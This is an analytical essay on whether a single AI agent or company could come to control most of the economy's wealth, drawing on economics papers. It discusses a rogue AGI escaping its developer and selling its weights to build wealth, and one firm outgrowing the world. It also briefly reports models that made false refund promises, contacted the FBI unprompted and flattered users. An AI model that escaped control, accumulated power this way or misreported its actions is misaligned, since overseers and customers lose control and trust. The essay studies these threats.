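AI could also make markets much cheaper to use. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes AI agents that search, negotiate and sign contracts for people and firms. Such an agent could collect hundreds of quotes at once, or start bargaining over a summer holiday house more than a year ahead. Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy.

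They leave open which direction those shifts would take, and they exclude superintelligent AI. By Coase's reasoning, firms would shrink if the cost of using markets fell faster than the cost of organising work inside a firm. A manufacturer that now employs its own lawyers, designers and drivers might then hire them by the hour.

Power could be concentrated even if firms were smaller. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents supplied by a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. If thousands of small firms all bought and sold through one company's agents, that company might have more influence over trade than any large manufacturer.

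Most of the evidence so far is about older technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Across American private industry, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. The ten largest companies made up about 38 per cent of the American stock market's value in 2025, double the 2010 figure.

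Firms that spent more on information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than in number of employees. But investors were also buying up small businesses and combining them. Such purchases made up 43 per cent of American buyouts in 2002 and almost 72 per cent in 2020. Computers may have made the combined companies easier to run, but it is hard to tell how many would have been formed anyway.

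There is much less direct evidence about AI. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models make all the main decisions for a small online shop. The model lost money and made some absurd choices. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so this is poor evidence about what they can do now, let alone about whether one could run an economy. The obvious test is whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as future work.

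A firm can also become richer without employing more people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Chatterji and colleagues think AI might help new firms, which have no old routines to change, or large ones, which can more easily get computing power. They also note that a competitor could probably build anything one founder could build with AI.

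### Running it badly

All these limits concern how well one owner could run an economy. Martinelli requires a planner to do as well as the market, so that each of 1,000 people in a town gets exactly the car they would have chosen. An agent that wanted control could give everyone the same grey car and would still be deciding what people produced and who received it.

Coase considered whether some people would pay for the pleasure of directing others. He didn't think this explained many firms, since most managers receive a salary for the job, but he mentioned small shopkeepers who were said to earn less than their own assistants. An agent that valued control for its own sake would also give up income to keep it, and would have much more money to lose than a shopkeeper.

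While the agent still had competitors, customers would go elsewhere if its bread cost more than other people's, and it would have to cover its bakeries' losses from other income. This is why Coase expected competition to keep firms to a sensible size. Once the agent owned every bakery and could stop anyone from opening a new one, its mistakes would still make bread worse or more expensive, but customers would have nowhere else to buy it. The Soviet state was in this position and kept control for decades, even though its citizens traded outside the plan.

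Growth from AI could also make the waste hard to notice. Suppose AI doubled what an economy could produce, and central control then wasted 30 per cent of that. People would still have 1.4 times as much as before. A neighbouring country with the same AI and many owners would produce twice as much as before, or 43 per cent more than the country with one owner. Dai, however, expected countries that put everything under one AGI to outcompete those that didn't. He would be right if the gains from shared goals were larger than the losses from having no outside prices, but nobody has measured either.

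## How much would a system that beats humans at many services earn?

Rising prices and owners who refuse to sell wouldn't stop an agent that got rich by selling services, because customers would come to it willingly, as they did to the newcomer on the island. The agent would need chips, electricity and buildings, but it could pay for them from its sales. Its wealth would depend on how much of the value of its work it could keep.

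Suppose an accountant charges $100 to prepare a tax return, and an AI system can do it at a cost of $1. If no other system can do this, the owner can charge $99 and keep $98, and the customer saves $1. If a second system can prepare the same return for $2, the first owner can't charge much more than $2, so he keeps about $1 and the customer saves about $98. The system's cost advantage over the accountant is the same in both cases, but the owner's profit depends on its advantage over the next-best supplier.

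### What innovators usually keep

If the second system can also do the job for $1, the owners will undercut each other until both charge $1 and neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the leading AI companies were close to it, because their prices seemed to barely cover the cost of running their models. In less than 20 months, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent.

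Prices kept falling in 2025. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (short pieces of text), and $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model released that August (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*). The cost of a finished piece of work didn't fall as much if GPT-5 used more tokens to do it.

The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) that innovators in the American economy kept a minuscule fraction of what society gained from their innovations. In a 2004 version of the study, he estimated the share at about 2.2 per cent for 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and their share then shrank by about a fifth each year. At those rates, an invention that saved people $100 a year for ever would earn its owner $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $35 in total.

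The 2.2 per cent figure is an average over many inventions that competitors could copy, and a seller with a lasting lead would keep more. If AI doubled world output, the gain would be about $126 trillion a year. Even a seller that kept only 2.2 per cent of it would receive $2.8 trillion a year, as much as the ten richest people own together.

A seller can also earn more than the value its work adds. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell suggests that without Amazon, people might have shopped at Walmart and been only a penny worse off, but the winning company still gets the customers. Something similar could happen in law or finance, where clients compete with each other. A client in a lawsuit may pay a great deal for a slightly better system if the other side has a good one.

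### When services become cheap

People usually buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper, but they may still spend less on it in total. Suppose people spend half their income on services that AI can do, such as accounting, and half on services that only people can do, such as nursing. AI then makes the first group 100 times cheaper. The cost-share formula for a scarce input also works here, with a starting share of 0.5 and a new price of 0.01:

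share = 0.5 × 0.01^(1−σ) / [0.5 × 0.01^(1−σ) + 0.5]

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the share of spending on AI services falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 100/101, or about 99 per cent. The table assumes that wages stay the same and that people who lose work in accounting find work in nursing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on AI services | What the same income buys, compared with before | The same, if AI services were free |
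|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as much | no limit |
| 2 | 99% | about 50 times as much | no limit |

When σ is 0.5, people soon have all the accounting they want and spend most of their money on nursing. Free accounting would at most double the value of what the economy produced. If all the accountants then became nurses, that value would double again, but after that only more or better nursing could make people richer.

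William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more goods in a day. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

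Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth, however good machines become at everything else. In recent work, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links and argue that they would make growth speed up only slowly, even if machines did most of the work.

All this depends on prices falling when costs do. Suppose instead that one seller supplies all the AI services and competes only with people. With σ at 0.5, the seller earns most by charging just less than people charge, so customers still spend half their money on each group. The accountants become nurses, and if the seller spends its income much as everyone else does, the economy produces twice as much of both services. The seller receives nearly half of all income, and everyone else can buy about as much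 as before.

If several sellers had the same technology, competition would let everyone else buy about three times as much as before. A seller with a 1 per cent profit margin on all AI services would then receive less than a thousandth of total income. Weak links protect people from a dominant seller only if it has competitors, because a sole seller can keep most of the gain even when nursing remains a bottleneck.

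Bottleneck tasks can also be hard to identify. Trammell repeats an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI system might have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. A count of the tasks that AI can do would therefore overstate what the AI's seller could earn at first. Once AI could handle the call too, she might hand over both tasks at once, so the income could arrive late and then grow suddenly.

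### Can one supplier stay ahead?

So far, no AI model has stayed ahead for long. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of what models can do, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These leads are for single models, so a company that kept replacing its own best model could lead for longer.

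Cheaper competitors follow the best models closely. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its owner. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An October 2025 estimate was three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

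These lags limit how long an owner can charge a high price for something only its model can do. But the comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system for its own use could be further ahead than the index shows.

The leading laboratories' revenue is growing fast but is still tiny compared with world output. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's equivalent figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

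Both figures are unaudited. Together they equal about 0.1 per cent of world output for 2026, and the two companies' actual contribution is smaller, because their revenue includes money they pass on to suppliers. Goldstein and Salib also note that the leading AI companies are losing a lot of money, which they attribute mostly to spending on research and growth.

### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

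When GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, Vipra and Korinek expected in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra then described the competition as fierce, but still thought the market might end up with one or a few firms.

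Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and each extra answer costs little. The same model can edit text, check computer code and give health advice, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries. Spending on computing power for the leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If training costs keep growing faster than sales, the market will have room for fewer firms.

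Many digital platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors in AI may be accepting losses now, hoping for the same result. We can therefore infer little from today's low prices about what the surviving AI companies would charge.

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with revenue. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for its users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. A competitor that could win a modest share of that revenue would have good reason to pay for training.

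A developer could also save a lot of money by staying slightly behind the leader. Goldstein and Salib explain that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a follower can get close to the leader's performance for a small fraction of the cost. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost only $125 million in two years.

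Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excluded the cost of the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now use the method without repeating the research.

Data from users could also help a leading company stay ahead, because a better product attracts more users, whose data can improve the product. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less than it used to. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method relies more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI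 found when one of its models began to flatter people.

Korinek and Vipra agree that user data isn't the main source of improvement. They add that people gain little from other people using the same AI system, unlike members of a social network. They worry more about habit, since a competitor may struggle to attract customers who are used to another product. Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to pay for two or more systems, for example because one is better at mathematics and another at writing code.

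Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should intervene in AI markets now. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action yet, because the large technology companies face competition from each other and from specialised developers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) favours early intervention, partly because a few companies already dominate some parts of the AI supply chain.

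Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, but much of the profit could go to the companies that supply them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics chips in data centres. If many AI companies compete for customers and all need chips from one supplier, the supplier can raise its prices until the AI companies make little profit. An AI company with its own chips, such as Google, would be in a stronger position. It could also refuse to rent computing power to its competitors.

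### Large sales and small profits

Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which AI companies earn little profit on very large revenues. World output grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion a year in revenue, together about 6 per cent of world output. Competition keeps their profit margins at about 1 per cent, similar to an American grocery shop's, so each company makes $100 billion a year in profit.

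The paper doesn't claim that this is the most likely outcome. The profits depend almost entirely on the margin. At 30 per cent, each company would make $3 trillion a year, more than the ten richest people own today. The four companies would still do only 6 per cent of the world's work.

A company with $10 trillion in revenue could have a lot of influence even if its profits were small. It would choose its suppliers and could decide which customers got new services first. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra think this put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. But if competing systems were nearly as good, a customer refused by the $10 trillion company could use one of those instead.

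### AI that improves its owner's AI

The most serious objection to expecting continued competition is that AI can help its owner build better AI, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with the best internal models can develop the next version faster, and that version then speeds up its work further. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, its owner might outpace every competitor.

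Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead, and each month of its lead makes its research 5 per cent faster than its closest competitor's. Its lead grows to about seven months after one year and 13 months after two. If research speed doesn't depend on the lead, the lead stays at four months. The lag of open-weight models has increased from three months to four, which is too small a change to show which is happening.

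Even a constant four-month lead could become more valuable if AI progress sped up, because the gap between what the two systems could do would be larger. A follower could still copy each advance four months later, but by then the leader might have won many customers or moved on to something better.

Other limits might slow the leader down. Korinek and Vipra point out that further progress may become harder too quickly for the feedback loop to keep increasing the lead. Trammell argues that adding researchers can speed up a project only so much, just as an unlimited number of engineers couldn't redesign an assembly line in five minutes. This limit exists partly because people find it hard to divide a large project among themselves, a difficulty that larger AI systems might overcome.

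A leader might also stop selling access to its best system. Competitors can study the answers of a model that is on sale, and sometimes train their own models on them, so withholding it would give them less to copy. The leader could use the model to run its own accounting firm, design drugs or trade shares, and keep the profits. But it would give up the income from selling access, and other companies could sell slightly worse systems to the customers it had turned away.

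Competition could even weaken the incentive to build better systems. Trammell describes economic models in which innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of their research. If competitors copy every advance within weeks, investors may stop funding new ones. Goldstein and Salib think the current market may be close to ideal, because a short lead rewards the innovator and followers then bring down the price. They think governments might do best to wait before intervening even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly.

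### If no task is left to people

Weak links limit what AI can earn only while there are essential tasks it can't do. If AI with suitable robots could do every job at least as well as people, including nursing, nobody would have to spend 91 per cent of their money on human services. Some people might still prefer a human nurse or musician. For other work, an employer wouldn't pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same job, and that cost could fall below what a person needs to live on.

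Korinek and Vipra write that, with AI of this kind, the market for foundation models (general-purpose models like GPT-4) would be the entire economy. They warn that if that market were concentrated, whoever controlled the leading systems would have unprecedented power.

The system's earnings would still depend heavily on competition. If many owners had equally good systems, prices would fall towards the cost of the chips, energy, land and materials the systems used. These inputs would become the new bottlenecks, and their owners would receive much of the income. An AI company that owned none of them might make little profit even if it did most of the world's work.

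A company with no close competitor could charge far more. A seller that supplied everything the world produces today would make about $1.3 trillion a year at a 1 per cent profit margin. At 30 per cent it would make $38 trillion, nearly twice the combined wealth of the world's billionaires.

It could earn that much only if its customers had the money to pay. People without jobs would need income from land, shares or the government. If the seller kept its profits in cash, its customers would have less to spend the next year and its sales would fall. To keep its sales up, it would have to spend or lend the money, or invest it in things other people owned.

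## Could one agent's wealth outgrow everyone else's?

An agent that invests its profits earns a return on them, which it can invest as well. If its wealth keeps growing faster than other people's, its share of all wealth rises even though nobody else gets poorer. Each year, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's changes by a factor of:

(1 + its growth rate) / (1 + their growth rate)

Suppose the agent starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, so the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 99. If its wealth grows by 30 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3 per cent, the ratio rises by about 26 per cent a year. The agent owns half of all wealth after ln(99) / ln(1.30/1.03) years, or about 20, and 90 per cent after about 29. The table shows other growth rates for the agent, with everyone else still at 3 per cent.

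| Agent's yearly growth | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 90% | Years from 0.01% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 239 | 353 | 479 |
| 10% | 70 | 103 | 140 |
| 30% | 20 | 29 | 40 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 | 14 |

Starting with a hundredth as much money only doubles the time the agent needs to own half of all wealth. The growth rate matters much more, and a high one is harder to keep up as the agent gets richer. When the agent owns 1 per cent of all wealth, a 30 per cent return is 0.3 per cent of the total, which it could take from other people without many of them noticing. When it owns half, the same return is 15 per cent of the total. If total wealth still grew by only 3 per cent that year, everyone else would have to lose 24 per cent of theirs. To keep its return at 30 per cent, the agent would have to create most of the new wealth itself.

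### What it could start with

An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might have no money. Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that it would still have something valuable to sell, because the developer spent a fortune producing its weights.

In their example, a company spends $1 trillion training an AGI called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet and offers its weights to a second company. A monopoly on Alice's work is worth one to three times the training cost. Competition halves the total profits, and the second company expects to win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. Xu and Shulman conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the second company. The top figure seems to leave out the halving, and would be $750 billion with it included.

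Even that may be too high because, as one reader pointed out, a second seller can cut profits by much more than half. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by about four months, a copy of Alice would also lose its value quickly. And if Alice sold its weights, the buyer would get all of Alice's abilities, which would make it harder for Alice to keep earning more than everyone else.

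Xu and Shulman compare Alice with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They write that he would need 13 years to catch up if his money grew twice as fast as the fund's. That figure is right if his fortune doubles every year relative to the fund's. If the fund earns 5 per cent a year and he earns 10 per cent, he needs about 198 years. But they think his knowledge of the fund's trading strategies could be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than to the 0.01 per cent he has in cash.

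The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose total wealth starts at that level, and one agent's wealth grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. An agent that started with $750 billion would own half of the total after about 27 years, and one that started with $50 billion would own half after about 39.

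### Spending less than everyone else

An agent can outgrow other owners by spending less, even if it earns no more on each dollar. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that the most patient people would end up owning all the capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other things besides labour used to produce goods. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) showed how this happens in a simple model. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that if nobody can borrow, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

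Suppose one family will keep its machines as long as they earn at least 3 per cent a year, and another needs 5 per cent. While machines earn more than 5 per cent, both families buy them. As machines become plentiful, each new one adds less to output and the return falls. Once it drops below 5 per cent, the second family sells its machines and spends the money, while the more patient first family keeps buying. The return settles at 3 per cent, and by then the first family owns every machine.

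The second family still earns wages, though. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts capital's historical share of income in rich countries at 20 to 40 per cent, so even someone who owned all the capital would have received less than half of all income. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* finds that less patient people may keep some capital if the population grows through newcomers who start with nothing.

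Families rarely stay patient for long, because sooner or later an heir spends the money. Trammell and Patel think this has been an important limit on the size of old fortunes. An AI system has no heirs, and may be easier than a person to hold to a fixed saving plan.

### Predicting better than everyone else

An agent might also earn more because it makes better predictions. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a market in which people buy tickets that pay $1 if a given event happens. Suppose it will rain on 60 per cent of days. The agent knows this, but everyone else thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Each day, they all spend the same small fraction of their wealth and divide the rest between tickets according to their beliefs. The agent therefore puts 60 per cent of its stake on rain and 40 per cent on dry weather, while the others put half on each.

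When it rains, the ratio of the agent's wealth to everyone else's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it stays dry, the ratio falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average growth per bet, in logarithms, is:

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

If the agent's wealth grows by about 2 per cent per bet relative to everyone else's, its share of all wealth rises from 1 per cent to half in roughly 230 bets, and to 90 per cent in roughly 340.

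In this model, the price of a ticket is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by their wealth. As the agent gets richer, the price of a rain ticket moves from 50 cents towards the 60 cents it is really worth.

| Agent's share of wealth | Price of a rain ticket | Agent's average growth per bet | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.1 cents | 2.0% | −0.04% |
| 50% | 55 cents | 0.5% | −1.5% |
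| 90% | 59 cents | 0.02% | −2.0% |

The agent moves the price against itself until it makes almost nothing on each bet. Its share of wealth still keeps rising, because the others now lose about 2 per cent per bet by buying overpriced dry-weather tickets.

This way of dividing a stake, which investors call the Kelly rule, gives the fastest long-run growth without much risk of going bust. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who follow roughly this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run.

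Saving can make up for bad predictions. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, equal to the logarithm of her patience minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. In the rain example, patience is the fraction of wealth a trader saves each day, and the penalty for putting the chance of rain at 50 per cent is 0.020. If the agent spent 4 per cent of its wealth each day and the others spent 2 per cent, the others' advantage in saving would be ln(0.98/0.96), or 0.021. This is slightly more than their penalty for being wrong about the rain, so the agent's share of wealth would slowly shrink towards zero.

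*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) also found that slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate a market. When investors differed only in their beliefs, the market removed those who were wrong, but with realistic numbers the process was "excessively slow". An agent that could make only one bet like the rain bet each year would need more than two centuries to own half of all wealth. An AI system that found hundreds of unrelated bets a day could be much faster, if that many exist.

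The result also depends on people being able to bet on every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when they can't, traders with wrong beliefs may survive. Few people can bet on their own careers or on house prices on their street, and someone who lives in her own house and never trades makes no bets she could lose. *The Market Organism* also assumes that the total amount of goods has an upper limit, and notes that its conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly, so they are least reliable in the kind of boom that advanced AI might cause.

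### Why people might refuse to trade

The losers in the rain example never learn, but they could protect themselves by copying the agent's predictions from the ticket price or by not buying tickets.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that private information alone won't make rational people trade if they start with the same beliefs and have already made every exchange that suits them. An offer is then evidence that the deal is bad for whoever receives it. If an agent that is never wrong about land offers to buy a farmer's field, the farmer should conclude that the field is worth more than the offer. He will sell only for some other reason, such as needing the cash.

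People do have such reasons, so some trade continues, but on worse terms. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $80 or $120, and only the agent knows which. A dealer has to quote prices to anyone who asks. If half the orders come from the agent, the dealer must charge $110 and pay $90 to break even. The agent makes $10 a share, and other people lose an average of $10 a share. If nine tenths of the orders come from the agent, the prices become $118 and $82. The agent makes only $2 a share, and other people lose an average of $18, so they will trade only in an emergency. The agent's profit is limited by how much other people are willing to lose, however good its information is.

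Blume and Easley (2008) report in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that economists have shown better-informed traders driving out others only in a very elaborate example, and only under some conditions. They say we can't yet learn much more about this from theory.

Profitable trades also run out. Suppose the agent finds shares that cost $100 and are worth $110, and each $1 billion it spends on them raises the price by $1. It makes about $95 million on the first billion. After $10 billion the price reaches $110 and the profit stops, at a total of about $480 million. That is a return of nearly 5 per cent for a fund with $10 billion, but less than half a per cent for one with $100 billion.

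Trading could therefore make an agent very rich, but its returns are unlikely to stay high once the agent owns a large part of the economy.

### Building new factories

An agent that builds factories doesn't need anyone to take the losing side of a bet or sell it a business, though it still has to buy land and materials at rising prices. Today, the supply of workers is mostly what limits it. As Trammell and Patel put it, a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. When rich people accumulate machines, the return on machines falls and wages rise, so this kind of inequality has tended to correct itself.

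If robots could do all the work, adding another would be useful no matter how many there already were. Trammell and Patel expect that nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. They think that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who started richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk.

Suppose $100 worth of robots can build $30 worth of new robots each year, after repairs. An owner who reinvests everything then increases their capital by 30 per cent a year, however much they have. Anyone else with the same robots can do the same, so if everyone reinvests everything, an agent with 1 per cent of the robots will always have 1 per cent. If only the agent does, and the others spend a third of their returns, it will own half the robots after about 57 years.

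To get there in 20 years, the agent would need better robots than other people have, or access to investments that others can't make. Trammell and Patel think large investors may keep their access to such investments. Private firms, which most people can't invest in, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital could keep growing for ever. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, he points out that the return on capital would always have to stay above what savers require, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that. Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If a $100 robot earns $40 in a year but loses $37 of its value because next year's model is better, its owner makes only 3 per cent. Albrecht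 thinks capital's share of income could plausibly rise to 60 or 70 per cent, but would reach 100 per cent only under extreme assumptions.

This is a good objection to the claim that owners will eventually receive all income, but it is less reassuring about a single agent, whose wealth would only need to grow faster than everyone else's for two or three decades. Obsolescence could even help an agent that designed new robots, because each new model would make other people's robots less valuable.

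### When larger economies grow faster

So far, each owner's growth rate has stayed the same. Forethought, a research organisation, considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got larger, because more output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output. It uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, and k determines how strongly size affects growth. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies that don't trade start with outputs of 3 and 2. At first, the larger economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the smaller by 2 per cent. After 30 years their outputs are 30 and 5, so the larger economy's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. After 33 years its share is 98 per cent. In the equation, its output becomes infinite a few months later. Real growth would reach some physical limit first, but perhaps not before the smaller economy had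 become insignificant.

Trade changes this, because countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or group of countries would need to produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

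The leader would then have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the strongest reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to places that already had factories and workers. For example, an AI system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. The American government would have to forbid many such sales, at a high cost to its own companies. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth stealing. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

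An agent with 1 per cent of the world's capital is far from having half of the world's output. If growth speeds up with size, everyone else would at first benefit more than the agent, as long as they traded with each other.

### One company against the world

Forethought thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before anyone caught up. It couldn't buy that much capital but might be able to build it. If it started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the $400 trillion that the rest of the world has now.

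Forethought first estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the process would take nine years instead of nine months. Forethought later added that the AI doing this work might be well beyond AGI, so faster doubling was more plausible than it had thought.

The length of a company's lead matters as much as how fast it grows. With a lead of four months, even a company that doubled its capital every month would reach only $16 trillion, or 4 per cent of what everyone else has, before others could start doing the same. It would also need a government that let it continue. But one company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country full of competing firms could, and would be less likely to make a sale that helped others catch up.

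### Progress in small steps

Robin Hanson has long doubted that one AI system would suddenly pull away from the rest of the economy. He doesn't rule it out, but said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, that many people overestimate the chance. His main reason is that innovation mostly comes in many small steps. In every academic field, the few most cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations. Locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps were only a small part of the total gain. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works.

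Hanson expects the same of AI, because he thinks intelligence consists of many specialised tools and not one powerful trick. It would be hard for one team to discover something that put it far ahead of everyone else. In the same interview he guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away. That looks much too long now, but his argument about small steps doesn't depend on it. The frequent changes of leader among AI models since early 2024 fit his argument well.

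His argument is stronger against a sudden takeover than a slow one. An agent whose wealth grows by 30 per cent a year doesn't need one great discovery, but it does need to stay ahead through thousands of small ones for 20 years or more, while others copy what they can. It might do that with a much larger or faster research effort than anyone else's, so it matters a lot whether using AI to improve its own AI would lengthen its lead.

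### AI systems that run shops

In public tests so far, AI systems have run only tiny businesses. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied a lot, and in one run it made a mistake about a delivery, tried to close the business, and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

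In 2025, Anthropic let a model run a real shop, which lost money partly because the model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Later models were much better at this. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a year-long version of Vending-Bench, though it sometimes promised customers refunds that it never paid. A return of about 1,500 per cent is possible here only because a vending machine needs so little money. To invest $1 trillion in the same way, an agent would need two billion vending machines, or about one for every four people on Earth.

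## Could people shut out by such a system trade among themselves?

An agent that did nearly every job better and more cheaply than people would leave many of them without customers. On a hopeful view, they could still earn a living by trading with the agent, since trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. If the agent wouldn't trade with them, they could trade with each other, much as Soviet citizens did outside the planned economy.

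### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The first half of this argument rests on comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a task, not on who does it better.

Suppose an islander can bake 4 loaves or mend 2 nets in a day, and the newcomer can bake 40 loaves or mend 4 nets. The newcomer is ten times as good at baking and twice as good at mending. But she gives up 10 loaves for each net she mends, while the islander gives up only 2, so he has a comparative advantage in mending.

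If he spends half of each day on each job, he ends up with 2 loaves and 1 net. If he mends nets all day, keeps one and sells the other to the newcomer for 5 loaves, he ends up with 5 loaves and 1 net. She gives up 5 loaves for her net, whereas mending one herself would have meant making 10 fewer loaves. Any price between 2 and 10 loaves would leave both of them better off.

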